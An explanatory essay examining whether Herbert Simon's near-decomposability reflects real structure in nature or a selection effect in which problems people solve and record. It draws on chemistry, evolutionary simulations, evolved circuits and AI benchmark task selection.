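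Astronomy shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Jupiter's pull on the Earth is never more than about one part in 18,000 of the Sun's, so an astronomer can treat each planet almost as if it were alone with the Sun. This is why Kepler's third law holds so well. Among three stars of similar mass circling close together, no such simple law relates distance to period, so neither Kepler nor the BACON program could have found one. *Modularity*, the programme of a workshop that the Konrad Lorenz Institute ran in October 2000, quotes Simon's remark that if the cards nature dealt to Kepler and Newton were not stacked, "it was at least a very lucky deal".

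### Why Simon thought the structure was real

Simon's main argument was that complex things form faster when they have stable parts, as his watchmaker parable illustrates, so most of the complex things that have had time to form have such parts. He also cited the energies of chemical bonds. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole. Hydrogen bonds, which often link one molecule to another, have about 10, and some other forces between molecules are weaker still. Grouping atoms by the strength of their bonds therefore identifies molecules. These figures come from instruments, so they can't be a product of limited human memory.

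He also explained why strong links tend to stay inside a group. An oxygen atom can form two covalent bonds. When two oxygen atoms join, each uses both bonds on the other, leaving only weak forces to attract other molecules. Electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges mostly cancel out within small pieces of matter, so gravity governs the movements of planets. People's capacity to interact is limited too, because they can hold only one conversation at a time.

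This explanation doesn't apply well to problems, because a decision has no fixed number of bonds to use up. The thickness of a wall can affect the boiler, the windows, the cost and the floor plan, and affecting one doesn't weaken its effect on the others. The people working on a house have limited time to talk, so their conversations will form clusters even if the dependencies between their decisions don't.

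Simon's "empty world hypothesis" holds that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible links, but if each part has strong links to only three others, a list of those 150 links describes the system tolerably well. However, a world can be nearly empty without being nearly decomposable, because a few scattered links can connect all the parts, as in Marengo and Dosi's random landscapes.

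Some of Simon's own evidence favours the explanation that people overlook what they can't divide. He reported that people who draw a face almost always start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then the details of each. He took this to mean that they remember the face as a kind of topical outline. Such an outline has no place for relations between details of different parts, so people tend to lose that information. A specification with a chapter for each department has the same gap, and someone who relied on it would underestimate how connected the departments are.

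Simon may also have started from an unusual sample. In an abstract for ISHPSSB (2001), a conference on the history and philosophy of biology, David Walton argues that Simon developed his approach to near-decomposability in the social sciences, not in biology. People with limited memories set up and run firms and government offices, so these would probably have weakly linked departments even if such structure were rare elsewhere.

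### Do nearly decomposable organisms improve faster?

By 2000 Simon thought the watchmaker argument left an important case unexplained. In his abstract for the KLI workshop, he wrote that systems that form when smaller ones meet by chance will very probably have many layers. But an animal grows from dividing cells that stay together and specialise, and it too consists of organs, tissues and cells. His 2002 argument, that natural selection raises the fitness of nearly decomposable organisms faster, was meant to cover this case.

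A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose an animal has ten organs and one mutation in 100 improves the organ it acts on. If the organs don't affect one another, one mutation in 100 improves the animal. Now suppose each mutation also alters the other nine organs, and any improvement is lost if one of them is harmed. If the links between organs are weak, so that each alteration has a 5 per cent chance of doing harm, about one mutation in 160 improves the animal and evolution slows a little. If the links are strong and the chance is 50 per cent, only about one in 51,000 does, and evolution nearly stops.

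The best-known simulation supporting Simon's claim is by Frenken and colleagues. According to Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, Simon was very excited shortly before his death about this work, in which nearly decomposable organisms soon reach higher fitness than the others and displace them. But the competitors differed only in how they divided the same landscape, so the simulation does not compare an organism with weakly linked organs to one with strongly linked organs.

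Selection acts on whole animals rather than on their capacity to change, so there must also be some way for it to produce weak links. At the KLI workshop, Lee Altenberg proposed that a new gene survives only if it brings some benefit without disturbing what already works, so genomes accumulate genes whose effects stay within a limited area. Lauren Ancel's simulations of RNA, presented at the same workshop, fit Simon's account less well. She evolved RNA sequences towards a target shape and found modular structures in the molecules that best withstood random changes. Modularity went with slower evolution in these simulations, and in extreme cases the molecules withstood change so well that their evolution came to a dead end.

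Other biologists question how much the theory covers. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues asked when an evolving population changes on two time scales, like the heat in Simon's building. They found that the conditions for this are hard to meet once organisms recombine their genes. Their result is about how populations change, so an animal's organs could still be weakly linked, but the 1961 theorem doesn't automatically apply to evolution.

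Watson points out that the links between modules need not be weak or unimportant. For example, a heating department may be able to narrow hundreds of possible systems down to two good ones without knowing anything about the walls. Dividing the work this way saves nearly all of the effort, even though the choice between the last two systems depends entirely on the walls.

### Counting only the problems that people solve

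Decomposable problems may seem common only because people solve and record them more often. Suppose 20 out of every 100 problems are decomposable, and people solve and record half of these but only 5 per cent of the other 80. The record would then hold ten solutions to decomposable problems and four to the rest, so about 71 per cent of recorded solutions would belong to decomposable problems. A reader who knew only the recorded solutions would think that most problems are decomposable, although only 20 per cent are.

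To correct for this, one has to know how much more often people solve decomposable problems than other problems. In the example, they solve them ten times as often. Decomposable problems make up 71 per cent of recorded solutions, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Dividing by ten gives 0.25 to 1 among all problems, or 20 per cent. If people solved decomposable problems only twice as often, the same 71 per cent would imply a larger share of all problems.

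| How many times as often people solve decomposable problems | Decomposable share of all problems, if it is 71 per cent of recorded ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71 per cent |
| 2 | 56 per cent |
| 5 | 33 per cent |
| 10 | 20 per cent |
| 50 | 5 per cent |

Nobody can work out the ratio from the solutions alone. Working it out requires a list of problems written down before anyone tried to solve them, a record of the failures, and a judgement about each problem's structure that doesn't depend on its solution. The Erdős problems partly meet the first requirement, though Erdős chose questions that interested him. OpenAI could meet the second by publishing the problems its model failed to solve, as Andrew Sutherland has asked.

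The judgement about structure is the hardest to get. Marengo and Dosi argue that finding the best division of a problem takes more work than solving it, so researchers can't expect to classify unsolved problems exactly. They could test pairs of choices for coupling, or write down a problem's constraints and measure its treewidth, but either method would miss dependencies that nobody has thought of. They would also have to agree on what to count. Wimsatt and Schank complain that a book on modularity they contributed to has "almost as many concepts of modularity as arguments for it".

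Even without any of this, a complete list limits what the share of decomposable problems can be. Suppose people have solved 14 per cent of the problems on it, and 71 per cent of those were decomposable. Decomposable problems then make up at least 10 per cent of the list, and at most 96 per cent if all the unsolved problems are decomposable too. If people had solved 80 per cent of the list, and 71 per cent of those were again decomposable, the share would be between 57 and 77 per cent. Lists on which nearly every problem has been settled therefore give the narrowest range.

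Written solutions can also look more divided than the work that produced them. A mathematician may have to adjust all the parts of an argument together for months, then publish it as six separate lemmas. If readers mistook two of the four tightly coupled problems in the example for decomposable ones, the apparent share of decomposable problems would rise from 71 to 86 per cent.

### Several ways to divide a fruit fly

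Counting nearly decomposable systems assumes that a system either has weakly linked parts or doesn't. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, doubts this. His *Complexity and Organization* (1974) compares a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Dividing the granite by chemical composition, density or heat conductivity gives roughly the same pieces each time, but dividing the fly by anatomy, physiology or embryonic development gives different parts whose boundaries cross. Similarly, the best way to divide the work on a house may be by trade when building it and by room when maintaining it. Whether a system is nearly decomposable can therefore depend on what one wants to do with it.

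Parts that were separate when a system formed may not stay separate. Callebaut reports that Wimsatt, drawing on the biologist Richard Levins, questioned whether one can still divide an organism into the levels from which it was assembled. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, descend from bacteria that lived on their own, for example, but most of those bacteria's genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and mitochondria can no longer live outside the cell. The history of assembly that Simon relied on explains how such a cell arose, but it doesn't show that the cell's parts are still independent.

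Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, also offers a way to judge whether parts are real. He calls something robust if people can detect it in several independent ways. If three methods each have a one in five chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 125. Simon's molecules pass this test, because grouping atoms by bond strength and by vibration frequency gives the same groups.

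But the methods may not be independent. Wimsatt describes the mesosome, which microbiologists took for a new structure inside bacteria because it appeared under a variety of treatments. They later concluded that their preparation of the cells had produced it. He also mentions IQ tests, whose designers chose new questions partly because the answers agreed with older tests. Two engineers who trace a program's dependencies from the same documentation could likewise agree only because they share a source. Watching which faults spread to which modules would give them a better check.

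William Bechtel and Robert Richardson take a more practical view in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). They treat the belief that a system divides into parts as a strategy that scientists adopt, and they follow cases in which it worked or failed. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Biochemists eventually found about a dozen enzymes, with late steps renewing substances that earlier steps need. Buchner's division was wrong, but it showed others where to look. The selection effect is weaker in fields where scientists stay with one system for decades, because they eventually learn about links that don't fit their first division. It should be stronger where researchers abandon difficult problems.

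### The complexity theorists' objection

Many researchers who study complex systems think Simon expected too much from weak links. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's 1962 essay, called Simon's assumption "a little optimistic". Cilliers agreed that complex systems have hierarchies, but said connections cut across them. Because these connections are nonlinear, nobody can predict their effects in general. He suggested treating complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable. *Simon on complexity*, a blog post about the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, calls Simon's view "decidedly pre-chaos" and notes that he added a discussion of chaos theory without changing his mind.

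Chaos alone doesn't rule out near-decomposability. The weather on Earth and the weather on Mars are both chaotic, and neither affects the other. But chaos changes how long one can ignore a weak link. In Simon's building, if the wall between two rooms insulates a thousand times better, one can ignore the link between them for about a thousand times as long. In a chaotic part where any small disturbance doubles every day, an outside influence of one part in a million takes about 20 days to become as large as the thing it disturbs. An influence a thousand times weaker takes 30 days, so weakening the link a thousandfold adds only ten days.

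Averages in such systems often stay predictable when details don't, which is why scientists can say more about next year's climate than about the weather on a given day. The objection therefore matters most for work where a single detail can decide the outcome. The blog post gives the 2011 uprisings in Arab cities as a plausible case, in which a broken phone chain might have changed what a crowd did, but it doesn't claim that social processes generally behave this way.

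### Designs that nobody planned

People may notice only the problems they can divide, so it helps to study designs that no person analysed while making them. Computer scientists can evolve such designs with a loop like AlphaEvolve's, but with random changes instead of a language model's proposals. Because the loop scores designs only on performance, researchers can check afterwards whether the best-scoring designs have modules.

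In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to tell a low tone from a high one, using a chip whose connections a computer could rewrite. He allowed it 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, which engineers normally use to keep the parts of a circuit in step. After a few thousand generations it worked, but its design did not divide into stages that an engineer would recognise. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. It also performed worse when he loaded the same design into another area of the chip, so it evidently relied on physical details of the area where it had evolved.

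Thompson's circuit shows that a tightly coupled solution can exist where people would have looked only for a modular one, and that a blind search can find it. It doesn't show that such solutions are common, and it is weak evidence about Simon's claim that they take too long to find, because 100 cells is a small system. The loss of performance after the move also shows a drawback of tight coupling that would not show up in a score on one chip.

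In a more systematic experiment published in 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simple logic circuits to test, for example, whether two inputs differ and another two also differ. This goal divides into two parts, but when it stayed fixed, the evolved circuits were mostly not modular. When the experimenters kept switching between goals that combined the same two parts in different ways, for instance by replacing "and" with "or", modular circuits evolved. *Computer simulation shows how evolution may have speeded up* (2007) describes later work by the same group, which suggests that changing goals can also make evolution faster than keeping one goal fixed.

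These results support Simon's link between modularity and speed only where goals change while their subgoals stay the same, because the experimenters chose goals of that kind. They also show that a decomposable problem can have a solution that isn't modular. Someone who judged problems by the structure of their solutions would therefore count too few decomposable ones, the opposite of the error in the calculation above.

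Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved modular networks in 2013 without changing the goal. The networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina. When the experimenters selected for performance alone, the networks were mostly not modular. When they also favoured networks with less wiring, the networks became more modular and performed better. This supports Simon's idea that limits produce structure, with the penalty on wiring acting as limited attention does for people. But the task already had two halves, so the experiment doesn't show what such a penalty would do on a problem that has no good division.

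### Which tasks get into a benchmark

Builders of AI benchmarks select tasks much more strictly than journals select problems. Each task needs instructions that contain everything a solver must know, and usually a program to score the result. METR's 2025 paper on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete describes a suite of self-contained, automatically scored tasks, mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike many real jobs, the tasks didn't require working with other people. METR also timed skilled people who were new to each task, so every task had to make sense to someone who knew nothing about the surrounding project.

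A task that a stranger can complete from written instructions has weak links to everything outside it, so it resembles a module that somebody has already cut out of a larger project. Suppose a laboratory does 1,000 hours of work a month and could write up 300 of those hours as such tasks. An agent that can do 90 per cent of that work and 30 per cent of the rest would complete 480 hours, less than half of the total. It would score 90 per cent on a benchmark made from only the written-up tasks. This may be one reason why OpenAI's researchers still stepped in so often on tasks much shorter than the horizons that METR measures.

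This selection doesn't make a task easy to divide internally. A task that takes a person 16 hours can contain choices that depend heavily on one another, and an agent that completes it has handled all of them. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that agents can take on larger pieces of work, but it doesn't show that real projects can be divided into pieces of that size. Selection can also make AI systems look weaker than they are, as when Bloom chose Erdős problems partly for their difficulty.

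### Changing the work so that it divides

A laboratory manager could answer that the natural share of decomposable problems hardly matters, because she can choose which problems to work on and how to pose them. Suppose only 20 per cent of problems divide well, but she can think of ten versions of her question. If the versions are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one divides well. On this view, the problems that people can divide are the ones that matter, because she will give those to her agents.

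Business history gives this reply some support. According to Egidi and Marengo, Simon observed that near-decomposability in the economy most often comes from dividing what used to be a single whole. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) cites a textbook view that designers favour modular products when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. Parnas made a program easier to divide without changing what it did, and AlphaEvolve's users turned months of engineering into short trials by writing an evaluator.

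The ten versions are unlikely to be independent, though, because versions of one question probably share its difficulties. The version that can be divided into parts may also answer a different question from the original, as a study of fuel bills could for the building firm.

Redesigning work also limits what it can produce. Egidi and Marengo imagine monkeys who produce text at random, first with pencils, then with typewriters and finally with tiles that carry English words. On a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar, the chance of typing "to be or not to be" in 18 keystrokes is about one in 6 × 10^25. With six tiles picked from a set of 1,000 words, it is one in 10^18, which is about 60 million times more likely. But a monkey with a typewriter can't draw, and one with tiles can't produce a word that isn't on a tile.

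Whether that loss matters depends on how much better the undivided version could have been, and in Frenken and Mendritzki's model the difference is small for very large systems. A firm that finishes a product in a tenth of the time may accept one that is 5 per cent worse. People have less choice when something outside their control sets the problem. Doctors can't switch to a different disease when the causes of the one they are treating are hard to separate, and an engineer who has to find out why a particular machine failed can't study a simpler machine instead.
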